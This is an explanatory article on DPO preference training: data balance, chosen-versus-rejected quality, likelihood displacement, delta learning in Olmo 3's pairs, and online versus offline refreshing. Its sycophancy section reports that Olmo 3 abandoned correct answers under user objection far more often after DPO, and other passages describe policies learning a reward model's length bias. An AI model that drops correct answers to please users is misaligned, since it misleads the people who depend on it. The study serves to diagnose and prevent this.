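Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix called AuxDPO, which adds a trainable offset to the implied reward of each response. The offsets can account for preferences that the policy can't express. A penalty keeps them to combinations that wouldn't change the reinforcement learning solution, at least for small changes to the policy. With AuxDPO, the average reward in the example is 1.20 for either set of counts.

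They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice exam questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. AuxDPO's 14-point gain is large for training on general chat data, and some of it may come from better use of the answer format. AuxDPO also used about 82 GiB of memory on most of the GPUs, while DPO used at most 29 GiB.

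Even a developer who uses plain DPO can count the comparisons of each kind in the dataset. Comparisons between a decent answer and a terrible one are easy to collect, so they can outnumber comparisons between the best answer and the next best. Limiting how many easy pairs each prompt contributes is a simple precaution.

### Better chosen responses or worse rejected ones

The developer must next decide whether to spend money on improving the chosen responses or on finding rejected responses that contrast more sharply with them. To address this question, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) works out which policy minimises the DPO loss for a given set of pairs.

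Suppose the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt come independently from two distributions, $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$. When a pair contains responses $a$ and $b$, the odds that $a$ is the chosen one are

$$\frac{\pi_c(a)\,\pi_r(b)}{\pi_c(b)\,\pi_r(a)}$$

DPO can match these odds exactly by giving each response an implied reward of $\log(\pi_c/\pi_r)$. The policy with those rewards is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

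This result holds even if the Bradley-Terry model doesn't describe the judges, but it assumes that the policy can represent any distribution and that the two responses are independent. The example with A, B and C violates the first assumption. Pairing passes and fails at random comes close to satisfying the second, but asking a judge to pick the better of two responses doesn't.

Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen responses limits how good the policy can become. They point out that if $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the optimal policy is the distribution of chosen responses.

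With the smaller values of $\beta$ that developers normally use, however, the optimal policy can show a preferred property much more often than the chosen responses do. Suppose a property appears in 60% of chosen responses, 50% of rejected ones and 50% of the reference model's own. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy shows it 60% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of 1.5 to 1 become $1.5^{10} \approx 58$ to 1, and the policy shows the property 98% of the time. Real training moves toward this optimum but stops well short of it. The policy can therefore become correct more often than the responses it learned from, but it can just as easily pick up a habit such as opening with a compliment.

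To test how much each side of a pair matters, Pan and colleagues started from the supervised fine-tuned version of Tülu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They took prompts from two public datasets, collected five responses to each prompt and used a reward model to rank them from "best" to "worst". The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after DPO. The rate before DPO was 12.7%.

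| Chosen | Rejected | UltraFeedback prompts | Open Assistant 2 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | High | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% | 19.3% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% | 19.2% |
| Best | Worst | 36.5% | 20.9% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% | 17.4% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% | 17.0% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% | 15.2% |

On the UltraFeedback prompts, improving the chosen response raised the win rate by nearly 11 points, while making the rejected response worse raised it by 3. In another experiment, changing only the rejected responses to widen the gap in reward-model score from 1.9 to 3.5 added 1.4 points. Improving the chosen responses while holding the gap roughly steady added 7 to 9 points.

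These results are good evidence about chat quality as AlpacaEval measures it, but weaker evidence about other skills. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, stayed between 78.6% and 80.8% in every row of the UltraFeedback column. DPO on every set of Open Assistant pairs lowered the model's score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as a word limit. With the weakest set, low against worst, the score fell from 74.3% to 66.5%.

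The experiments also suggest that a developer with excellent chosen responses may not need pairs. Supervised fine-tuning on the best UltraFeedback responses alone gave a win rate of 35.8%, compared with 36.5% for the best DPO run in the table. When the chosen responses are much better than anything the policy writes, imitation may provide most of the benefit, so it is a useful baseline. Pairs are more valuable when the chosen responses are only somewhat better than the rejected ones, because imitation can't make the policy better than its examples.

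### Responses that no pair contains

Pan and colleagues also prove that if a high-reward response never appears in the data, a step of DPO leaves its probability unchanged. The proof assumes that training can change each response's log-ratio independently, as if the model were a table with one entry per response.

A language model shares its parameters across responses, so training on one response changes the probability of others. In the example with A, B and C, if the dataset contained only comparisons of A with C, DPO would settle at $\theta = 1$, and the probability of B would fall from 33% to 9% although B appears in no pair. Sharing can also help, and developers rely on it whenever they expect a model trained on a few thousand problems to solve new ones. The theorem is therefore best read as a warning that nothing in the data directly supports a missing response, even though training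 can still change that response's probability.

Shared parameters also explain how DPO can lower the probability of the chosen response. Razin and colleagues named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). Let $g_c$ be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability, meaning the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest, and let $g_r$ be the same for the rejected response. A DPO update moves the parameters along $g_c - g_r$. For a small step, the changes in the two log-probabilities are proportional to

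$$\text{chosen: } \|g_c\|^2 - g_c \cdot g_r \qquad\qquad \text{rejected: } g_c \cdot g_r - \|g_r\|^2$$

The gap between them always grows, because subtracting the second change from the first gives $\|g_c - g_r\|^2$. But the chosen response loses probability whenever $g_c \cdot g_r$ is larger than $\|g_c\|^2$. For example, if $g_c$ has length 1, $g_r$ has length 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, the log-probability of the chosen response changes by −0.6 and that of the rejected one by −2.4, so the loss falls even though both responses become less likely.

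This is most likely when the two responses are similar, so that their gradients point in nearly the same direction, and when the model assigns the rejected one a lower probability, which tends to make its gradient larger. A pair meets both conditions when the rejected answer is a copy of the chosen answer with an unusual error inserted. Such pairs look ideal to a person because they isolate a single mistake.

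The lost probability goes to responses outside the pair. Some may be acceptable paraphrases of the chosen answer, while others may be mistakes that no judge has seen. A fall in the chosen response's probability is therefore not always harmful. In verifier-labelled mathematics, for example, the policy may be moving from one correct solution to another. The fall is more worrying if the policy's own samples are getting worse at the same time.

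One remedy is to add an imitation loss on the chosen responses, which pulls their probability back up. Another, DPOP, penalises the policy when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. Neither remedy fixes unbalanced comparisons. On the example's unbalanced counts, DPOP ended with an average reward of 0.97, the same as IPO.

### Olmo 3's pairs and delta learning

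The Allen Institute for AI released the training data and the checkpoints between stages for its open language model Olmo 3, so it is one of the few recent models for which outsiders can study the effect of a DPO dataset. The 7-billion-parameter instruction model went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then RLVR. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the 260,000 pairs used for DPO.

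For about half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B, a fairly strong model, wrote the chosen response, and Qwen3-0.6B, a very small one, wrote the rejected response. No judge compared them. Geng and colleagues proposed this method, called delta learning, in 2025. It is based on the idea that a policy can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even if neither is better than what it could write itself. The calculation with the 60% property shows why that is plausible.

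For another 125,000 pairs, 23 open models wrote responses and GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse ones. The last 10,000 pairs came from synthetic multi-turn conversations. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Olmo 3 developers found that the delta pairs and the judged pairs complemented each other.

The developers also controlled response length in their pairs. This lowered benchmark scores after DPO but produced a better model after reinforcement learning. A developer who plans a later stage should therefore be wary of choosing a dataset by the model's scores straight after DPO, particularly on benchmarks whose judges favour long answers.

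Delta learning is cheap because a single rule labels everything. The weakness is that two models differ in many ways besides quality, and the same differences appear throughout the dataset. Suppose a surface feature, such as bullet points, appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen model's responses and $p_r$ of the rejected model's. Curci and colleagues show that someone who looked only at that feature, and guessed whenever it didn't distinguish the responses, would identify the chosen one with probability

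$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the larger model uses bullet points in 70% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, bullet points alone predict 70% of the labels. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change this. The percentage can also be low across the whole dataset but high within each subject. If the larger model uses more headings for mathematics but fewer for code, the two differences may cancel in the average, but a language model can distinguish mathematics from code and learn both patterns.

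When the responses come from many models, the model that uses more bullet points in a pair will sometimes write the chosen response and sometimes the rejected one, so bullet points become a weaker predictor of which response was chosen. They still have some predictive value if better models generally use more of them.

To see whether this matters in practice, Curci and colleagues took the preference dataset for an earlier model, OLMo 2 1B, and regenerated its responses several times, each time with a different pair of models. They then trained OLMo 2 1B on each version. The original data, built with many models and a judge, raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while the single-pair versions lowered it by 0.1 points on average. The original data also did better for six other models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

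This comparison changes both the number of models and the use of a judge, so it can't show that style alone causes the gap. Two other findings suggest that style contributes, though. Adding more models without a judge recovered part of the lost performance for most of the models tested. Policies trained on single-pair data also separated chosen from rejected responses more accurately during training but did worse on benchmarks, as expected if they were learning an easy clue such as style.

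### Sycophancy without sycophantic pairs

The Olmo 3 pairs affected how often the model gives up a correct answer under pressure, which is harder to detect than a preference for bullet points. Blank and colleagues measured this by asking the model 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it and the other models in the study all answered correctly, then having the user object. They used eleven objections, ranging from "Are you sure?" to a claim that a textbook disagrees. The sycophancy rate is the share of answers that the model changed to a wrong one.

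After supervised fine-tuning the rate was 12%. After DPO it was 32%, and it stayed at about that level through RLVR.

The training pairs contain almost nothing that resembles this test. Only 4% are multi-turn conversations, and a search found only 11 pairs in which the user corrected a fact. In those 11, the user was usually asking for an update that the model had missed, and both responses complied. A language model judged every pair and found that 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones endorsed the user's stance. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time. Anyone reading the pairs one by one would conclude that they discourage sycophancy.

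However, Qwen3-32B, which wrote the chosen responses in the delta pairs, is 22.5 times as sycophantic on the same test as Qwen3-0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones. Training on the delta pairs alone gave a sycophancy rate of 35%. When the researchers reversed the labels, so that the small model's responses were chosen, the rate fell to 0.6%, well below the level before DPO. Both runs used the same prompts and responses, so the effect must come from some difference between the two models' writing.

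Reversing the labels is a diagnostic test, not a fix, because it teaches the policy to prefer the weaker model's answers. The 0.6% rate also doesn't show that the policy became more truthful. A model that never changes its answer would score zero, and the test doesn't check whether the policy accepts a correction when the user is right.

Blank and colleagues then trained 15 policies on responses from different pairs of models, each pair from one family. They predicted each policy's sycophancy from $\ln(s_c/s_r)$, the log of the chosen model's sycophancy rate divided by the rejected model's, which explained about three quarters of the variation ($R^2 = 0.76$). This predictor follows the density-ratio formula but uses the teachers' sycophancy rates in place of their full distributions. The larger model in a family is usually both more capable and more sycophantic, so the correlation may partly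 reflect other differences between the models. The reversed labels are stronger evidence that the direction of the comparison matters.

The effect also occurs with Tülu 3 and with losses other than DPO. Tülu 3 became slightly less sycophantic after its original DPO stage, whose pairs came from a pool of models and a judge. When the researchers regenerated the responses to the same prompts with the two Qwen models, DPO more than doubled its sycophancy rate. On the Olmo data, six related losses, including IPO, produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, which suggests that most of the effect comes from the contrast with the rejected responses.

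The researchers couldn't find a small set of pairs whose removal would reduce sycophancy. They first used a method that compares the model's internal activations before and after DPO, then looks for training pairs that push in the same direction. In earlier work, filtering out 30,000 pairs with this method had removed 63% of a different unwanted behaviour, but dropping 60,000 pairs here didn't reduce sycophancy. A second method was meant to select the 25,000 most sycophantic delta pairs, but under Olmo 3's training settings its selection made no difference compared with a random 25,000.

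The signal for sycophancy appears to be spread thinly over the whole dataset. Sycophancy grew steadily with the number of randomly chosen pairs, and about 75,000 pairs were enough to match the official DPO model. A developer could therefore discard most of the dataset at random and still train a sycophantic model.

The more promising fix is to change which models write the responses. Training on only the judged pairs increased sycophancy less than half as much, probably because responses from a pool of models contain fewer extreme contrasts. A judge that prefers answers from larger models may still bring back some of the bias. These experiments used policies with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested one kind of sycophancy, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown. But a rule that picks responses by their author rewards everything the author does, so the same problem should occur with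 other traits.

### What DPO on verified pairs improved

A preference pair is more reliable when the preferred response is chosen by checking the work than when it is chosen because a larger model wrote it. *Sequent-Prover* trains agents to solve problems with the help of Z3, a program that tests whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once. The agent translates a problem into constraints, runs Z3, corrects errors and then gives an answer.

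A teacher model attempted each problem several times. A chosen attempt had to reach the right answer and include at least one meaningful Z3 run based on the problem's own facts. A rejected attempt either failed or reached the right answer with weak support. Some pairs therefore rank one correct attempt below another. This would be a labelling mistake if only the final answer mattered, but it lets the pairs teach the agent how to work as well as what to answer.

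The evaluation gave each model four attempts at 7,254 problems. The table shows the results for the smallest model, with 4 billion parameters.

| Training stage | Average accuracy | All four attempts right | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 85.6% | 64.1% | 97.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.0% | 89.2% | 99.5% |
| DPO after fine-tuning | 97.0% | 91.7% | 99.8% |

Supervised fine-tuning produced most of the improvement. DPO then made the model more consistent, raising the share of problems it solved on every attempt by 2.5 points. The DPO model solved 25 problems that the fine-tuned model had missed on all four attempts and missed 8 that the fine-tuned model had solved, a net gain of 17.

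These results don't establish that DPO only makes a model more reliable at what it can already do. The fine-tuned model had left only 33 problems unsolved, so there was little room for DPO to show new abilities. Some of the 25 may also have needed only a fifth attempt from the fine-tuned model. A harder set of problems, with many more attempts per problem, would better test whether DPO adds new abilities. The gain in consistency is useful either way for an agent that gets only one attempt in use.

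### Checks before training

Before training, a developer should count how many chosen and rejected responses each model wrote for each subject. If one model wrote nearly all the chosen responses, the traits typical of its writing will predict which response is labeled as chosen. The developer should also count how often the best available response to a prompt appears in a comparison, and check which responses it is compared with.

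A simple classifier can show how well surface features predict which answer in a pair is preferred. The developer trains it only on features such as length, headings, bullet points and opening phrases, then tests it on prompts it hasn't seen. Accuracy near 50% means that these features reveal little about the label. Higher accuracy doesn't prove there is a problem, since good answers to some questions really are longer. But if the classifier is right 90% of the time, the policy can lower its loss a long way without learning anything about correctness. The developer should test each subject separately, in case opposite patterns in different subjects cancel out in the average.

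Scoring the pairs with an independent reward model can reveal doubtful labels. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) did this for five open datasets in *When Data Is the Algorithm*. In four of them, including UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, the reward model gave the chosen response the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs. Its scores matched the labels more often in the fifth, which contains only code, perhaps because a missing feature or a syntax error is easier to recognise.

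This doesn't mean that 20–30% of the labels are wrong, because the reward model makes mistakes, many pairs are close, and the model was trained on preference data that may share the labels' biases. The disagreements are most useful as a list of pairs for a person to inspect. Djuhera and colleagues found that filtering by a single signal wasn't enough. They combined the reward scores with ratings of prompt quality and task type to build a mixture that was 30% smaller than the best of the five datasets and gave better results on key benchmarks.

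None of these checks would have caught the sycophancy in Olmo 3's pairs. To catch it, the developer has to test the models that write the chosen and rejected responses for behaviours that matter, such as sycophancy, refusals and invented facts. This takes far less work than auditing 260,000 pairs. If one model shows a behaviour several times as often as the other, that is a reason to change one of the models or mix in others. A pilot run helps too, but one with a few thousand pairs may miss an effect that builds up over tens of thousands.

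### Checks during training

Most DPO software reports the margin between chosen and rejected responses and the share of pairs that the policy ranks correctly. Both can improve while the policy gets worse. The developer should also plot the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses as separate lines. If both are falling, the developer should read what the policy now writes in place of the chosen responses.

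Tracking the policy during DPO training requires sampling from it at regular intervals, on prompts outside the training set. A verifier can grade the samples where one exists. For other prompts, a judge that didn't help build the pairs can compare the samples with the starting model's answers. Length and repetition are also worth recording because they often change before anything else does.

Developers should run behavioural tests before and after DPO, and again after any later stage. Comparing Olmo 3's released checkpoints was enough to reveal its sycophancy rate. If the results of a test get worse, repeating DPO with the labels reversed can help trace the cause. If the behaviour then changes in the opposite direction, as it did with the Qwen pairs, this suggests that the contrast between the two sets of responses is responsible. If it gets worse in both runs, the training settings or the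 prompts are more likely causes.

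## Refreshing the responses while training

Fixed pairs can't correct mistakes that the policy starts making only during training. With an automatic labeller, the developer can keep refreshing the pairs with the policy's new responses.

Iterative DPO refreshes the responses in large rounds. It trains on the whole dataset, generates new responses with the resulting model, and trains again. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* classes it as online DPO, although the responses may be thousands of updates old by the end of a round. Semi-online training refreshes the generating model more often, every $s$ updates.

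### Changing the age of the responses in mathematics

Lanchantin and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of refreshing. They started every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, and kept the labeller the same while varying $s$ and the loss. For mathematics, they used about 260,000 problems from NuminaMath. They excluded proofs because they are hard to check, multiple-choice questions because they reward guessing, and synthetic problems because their answer keys may be wrong. A program compared each final answer with the answer key.

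The table gives the average accuracy over 50 sampled answers per problem, with standard errors in brackets.

| Training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath test set | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 (1.6) | 33.9 (0.6) | 23.7 (5.2) |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 (1.6) | 36.4 (0.6) | 28.8 (7.0) |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 (1.2) | 39.3 (0.4) | 35.1 (5.3) |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 (1.1) | 39.4 (0.5) | 31.4 (4.3) |
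| Online DPO | 58.7 (1.2) | 39.6 (0.5) | 32.9 (5.2) |
| GRPO | 58.1 (1.3) | 38.8 (0.5) | 33.6 (5.1) |

Offline DPO gained 6.3 points on MATH-500 and online DPO gained 11.3. The 5-point difference is about two and a half times its standard error, and the 3.2-point difference on the NuminaMath test set is about four times its standard error. The AMC23 scores are too noisy to add much evidence. Online DPO and GRPO differ by less than a point on all three tests, and refreshing the responses every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing them after every update.

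These standard errors reflect the randomness of sampling answers from a finished model. They leave out the variation between repeated training runs, so the order of the four runs with fresh responses means very little.

The runs with different values of $s$ also differed in their reference model. Lanchantin and colleagues updated it at each refresh in the semi-online and online DPO runs, but kept the original one in offline DPO. They did this because, with a fixed reference model, online DPO's responses could shrink to almost nothing and its validation reward fell. The starting model's short answers were more often correct than its long ones, and the policy learned to favor short answers far too strongly.

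Some of online DPO's advantage could therefore come from updating the reference model during training. But GRPO kept its reference model fixed and reached about the same accuracy, so fresh responses can produce a gain of this size without those updates.

### The same comparison on chat

Lanchantin and colleagues then trained on 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A reward model scored the responses. DPO used the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. The reference model stayed fixed in every run. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with standard errors, and scores on Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark with harder prompts. GPT-4-1106 and GPT-4o each judged both benchmarks.

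| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 (1.3) | 32.0 (1.6) | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 (1.5) | 39.4 (1.7) | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 81.6 (1.0) | 61.1 (1.6) | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | 78.7 (1.2) | 58.5 (1.5) | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 (1.0) | 62.8 (1.5) | 60.1 | 50.4 |
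| GRPO | 75.2 (1.2) | 59.1 (1.4) | 55.0 | 54.3 |

Every run with fresh responses beat offline DPO in all four columns. On AlpacaEval, online DPO beat it by 30 points with one judge and 23 with the other. The choice of loss made a smaller difference, and which loss scored higher depended on the test. Online DPO was 8 points ahead of GRPO on AlpacaEval with GPT-4-1106 as judge, but 4 points behind on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o.

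Part of offline DPO's deficit may come from repetition rather than from the age of the responses. The 1,500 updates used 32 prompts each, which amounts to about 48 passes over the 1,000 prompts. A run that reuses one fixed pair per prompt trains on that pair about 48 times, while an online run can train on 48 different pairs. Generating new responses from the frozen starting model on every pass would be a cleaner control.

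The reward model also gave higher scores to long answers, and the policies trained on fresh responses learned to write them. Lanchantin and colleagues chose checkpoints by a length-normalised reward to limit this, but the judges may share other biases with the reward model.

Several smaller experiments on mathematics also suggest that the loss is secondary. Training on every combination of correct and incorrect responses, instead of one random pair, made no substantial difference. Neither did combining the DPO and GRPO losses. Adding an imitation loss on the chosen response didn't help, probably because that response's probability hardly fell in these runs.

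For this model, then, most of the advantage that people might credit to an online algorithm came from the fresh responses, and DPO could use them about as well as GRPO. All of this evidence comes from one starting model of one size, with one reward model for chat. Lanchantin and colleagues didn't run PPO, so their results aren't direct evidence about it.

### Mixing verifier and reward-model labels

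A developer usually wants a model that is good at both mathematics and conversation. Lanchantin and colleagues tested several ways of combining the verifier and the reward model, all with online DPO. In the last row of the table, each batch contained both kinds of prompt, and the verifier labelled the mathematics responses while the reward model labelled the chat responses.

| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o |
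|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 (1.6) | 32.0 (1.6) |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 (1.2) | 36.2 (1.6) |
| Chat only | 35.0 (1.6) | 62.8 (1.5) |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 (1.6) | 78.8 (1.6) |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 (1.2) | 71.9 (1.5) |
| Both together | 57.3 (1.4) | 65.6 (1.3) |

Training on chat alone lowered the model's MATH-500 score by 12 points. Refreshing the responses doesn't preserve a skill that the labeller isn't checking. Training on mathematics first didn't help, because the chat stage then erased the gain. Mixing the two kinds of prompt kept nearly all of the improvement in mathematics and slightly raised the chat score. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that training on verified mathematics helps with chat because the chat benchmarks include some mathematics and coding prompts.

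The scores of the two-stage runs are harder to interpret. The run that ended with chat used up to 100,000 chat prompts, compared with 1,000 for the chat-only run, so its 78.8% may be due more to the extra data than to the order of the stages.

### Why stale responses slow learning

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains the advantage of fresh responses through coverage. Suppose the starting policy gives a good kind of answer only 1% of the time, while the best policy that the KL penalty allows would give it half the time. If the starting policy writes two responses, only about 2% of pairs will contain one good answer and one ordinary answer to compare ($2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99$). Pairs from the best policy would contain that comparison 50% of the time, about 25 times as often.

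If the first round of training raises the share of good answers to 20%, then 32% of new pairs contain the useful comparison, even though the labeller is no better than before. If the learner keeps sampling from the starting policy, only 2% of new pairs contain it.

Kim and colleagues generalise this by describing each response with a set of numerical features. Their coverage coefficient, $C$, is the largest ratio, over all directions in feature space, of the variance under the best policy to the variance under the sampling policy. A value near 1 means good coverage. In the example, the only feature is whether the answer is good, its variance is $p(1-p)$, and $C$ is again about 25.

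Let $\varepsilon$ be the error that the developer will accept in the policy's parameters, and $R$ a limit on how far the best policy's parameters are from the starting ones. Leaving out constants and some logarithms, the numbers of pairs needed are

$$n_{\text{offline}} \gtrsim \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2} \qquad\qquad n_{\text{on-policy}} \lesssim \ln\!\frac{R}{\varepsilon} \times \max\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\, C\right)$$

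The logarithm in the second expression is the number of rounds, and the maximum is the number of pairs in each. In offline training, the number of pairs needed for coverage is multiplied by a factor for precision. On-policy training avoids this multiplication because coverage improves before the policy needs to be precise. With $C = 1{,}000$, $R = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the offline learner needs 100,000 pairs and the on-policy learner needs about four rounds of 2,500. The full proof has large constants, so these numbers show how the data requirements grow but can't predict how many pairs a real training run needs.

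Refreshing also has limits in theory. The first batch must contain roughly $C$ pairs under either method. If the starting policy gives a good answer once in a million attempts, the first refresh will have nothing to reinforce. Each later round reduces the squared error by a constant factor until it reaches a floor of about $R^2/n$, where $n$ is the number of pairs per round. Reducing the error further requires larger batches. Under a further assumption about how quickly coverage improves, Kim and colleagues recommend large batches at the start while coverage is poor, smaller ones in the middle, and a large final batch for precision.

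### How far the bounds apply

To prove the bounds, Kim and colleagues assume that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the labeller reports them faithfully. If the labeller is biased, the policy converges to the biased preferences, so refreshing the responses fixes poor coverage but not bad labels. They also make three assumptions that are not true of a language model: that the policy is a simple function of fixed features, that it can represent the best policy exactly, and that each round finds the lowest possible loss.

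The offline bound is also a worst case. For some starting policies no offline method can do better, but an ordinary dataset may be much easier to learn from. The bound applies to pairs sampled from the starting policy. If another model wrote the responses, that model's coverage matters instead, and it could be better or worse.

Kim and colleagues found a smaller gap than Lanchantin and colleagues did. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, using a reward model to label the responses. The trained model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 32.0% before training to 39.8% after one round of on-policy DPO and 45.4% after three. Offline DPO, with three passes over fixed pairs, reached 41.3%. The 4-point gap may be smaller because this experiment refreshed the responses only between rounds, and because the offline run repeated each pair 3 times rather than dozens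 of times. Offline DPO did slightly better on some other benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions (57.2% against 55.5%).

They also trained a smaller model on summarisation and averaged the results over five runs. With fixed pairs, performance levelled off early and then fell after the first pass, while with fresh pairs it kept improving over five rounds. Because the results are averaged over several runs, they are good evidence that reusing old pairs can lower performance.

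### Fresh responses without labels

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Song and colleagues (2024) used a coverage argument of this kind to justify a method called HyPO. HyPO trains on fixed pairs but also samples unlabelled responses from the current policy. It uses those samples to estimate the policy's KL divergence from the reference model and penalises the policy for moving too far.

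DPO on its own compares the policy with the reference model only on responses in the dataset, so the policy can drift towards other responses without raising the loss. This drift shows up in samples from the current policy, which HyPO uses to compute a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Once the penalty keeps the policy close, the theory needs good coverage only of policies near the reference model. Chen and colleagues point out that this coverage is still a separate assumption, because the penalty doesn't provide it. HyPO is most useful when responses are easy to generate but expensive to label.

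### When the reference model moves too

A developer who refreshes the responses must also decide whether to update the reference model. Kim and colleagues advise against it. If each round starts from the previous policy and solves the KL-penalised objective completely, then after $K$ rounds the policy is

$$\pi_K(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{K r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original reference model. Five rounds with $\beta = 0.1$ have the same effect as one round with $\beta = 0.02$, and with enough rounds the policy gives only the highest-scoring response.

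Their experiments offer only mild support, because the differences in win rate are about one percentage point. REBEL, a related method that moves its reference point each round, reached a win rate of 43.8% on AlpacaEval in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version that corrects for the movement rose to 44.1%.

In practice, updates stop well short of solving the objective, which is probably why Lanchantin and colleagues could update the reference model many times in mathematics without ruining the policy. Compounding these updates is also less dangerous with a verifier than with a reward model, because even an extreme policy is still being trained towards correct answers. It seems sensible to start with a fixed reference model and update it only if training becomes unstable, as it did when the mathematics responses collapsed. Each update of the reference model effectively weakens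 the KL penalty.

### Pairs written by another model

An improved policy generates better responses, so refreshing them changes their quality as well as their age. Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen responses had the largest effect on offline DPO, so fresh responses may help mainly because the chosen ones are better.

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) argue instead in *CROCO* that what matters is whether the policy wrote the responses itself. They trained EuroLLM-9B, a European language model, on preference pairs in seven languages. Before training, the model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and a reward model scored them. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and the response whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the mean became the rejected one. They repeated this with responses from aya-3B, a smaller model.

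EuroLLM-9B improved by an average of 0.4 points over the seven languages on EuroEval, a set of language-understanding tests, when trained with its own responses, and by 0.2 when trained with aya-3B's. Italian went against the overall result, and without it the averages are 0.7 and 0.25. Zhang and colleagues say that the effect appears whichever model supplies the responses, and conclude that the gap is due to the source of the responses, not their quality.

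The experiment can't support so broad a claim, because it used one outside model, aya-3B, to train one policy. Aya-3B's responses also had lower reward scores, so the chosen ones were probably worse. It was sampled at a temperature of 0.1, compared with 0.7 for EuroLLM-9B, which probably made its 64 attempts more alike and left less variety to choose from. Given Pan and colleagues' finding, we would expect a smaller gain for each of these reasons, so the two results don't conflict.

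An experiment to separate the effect of a response's source from that of its quality would need pairs from the policy and from another model with matching reward scores. If the policy still learned less from the other model's pairs, source would matter independently of quality. According to *CROCO*, Tajwar and colleagues (2024) took roughly that position, arguing that mediocre on-policy data is better than off-policy data. The answer is more conditional under the coverage analysis, because another model may write good answers far more often than the starting policy does. Zhao and colleagues likewise note that outside examples can demonstrate behaviour that a model wouldn't reliably produce by itself. A reasonable plan is to use a stronger model's responses on prompts where the policy almost never succeeds, and the policy's own responses once it sometimes does.

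*CROCO* also reports a result that seems to count against refreshing. On Danish tests, offline DPO improved EuroLLM-9B by about 0.6 points, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score. Zhang and colleagues suspect that online training amplified the reward model's biases. But the online run chose from 16 responses per prompt and the offline run from 64. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 64 is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 16 about 1.8. The offline run may have improved more because its chosen responses were better. Zhang and colleagues call the result suggestive, since it covers one language and one online method.

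### Choosing how often to refresh

The main reason to choose a larger $s$ is speed. When $s = 1$, the training hardware waits for each batch of responses and the generating hardware then waits for each update. With a larger $s$, the generator can work ahead while training continues. If a batch takes $G$ seconds to generate and label and $T$ seconds to train on, and each task has its own hardware, the average time per update is

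$$\max(G, T) + \frac{\min(G, T)}{s}$$

plus the time for copying the new weights, divided by $s$. With $G = 60$ and $T = 40$, an update takes 100 seconds at $s = 1$, 64 at $s = 10$ and 60.4 at $s = 100$. Refreshing every 10 updates therefore gives 90% of the possible saving. Much larger values make sense mainly when copying weights is slow, or when generation and training share the same hardware and switching between them takes a long time.

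The number of updates between refreshes should also be judged against the size of the dataset. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, 100 updates used 6,400 prompts, or about 2.5% of the problems. In their chat runs, 100 updates would have gone through every prompt three times, and they found this setting too unstable to use. The chat runs also used a $\beta$ of 0.01, a tenth of the value for mathematics, so the policy had to move ten times as far in log-probability to reach the same margin. A small dataset and a small $\beta$ are both reasons to refresh sooner.

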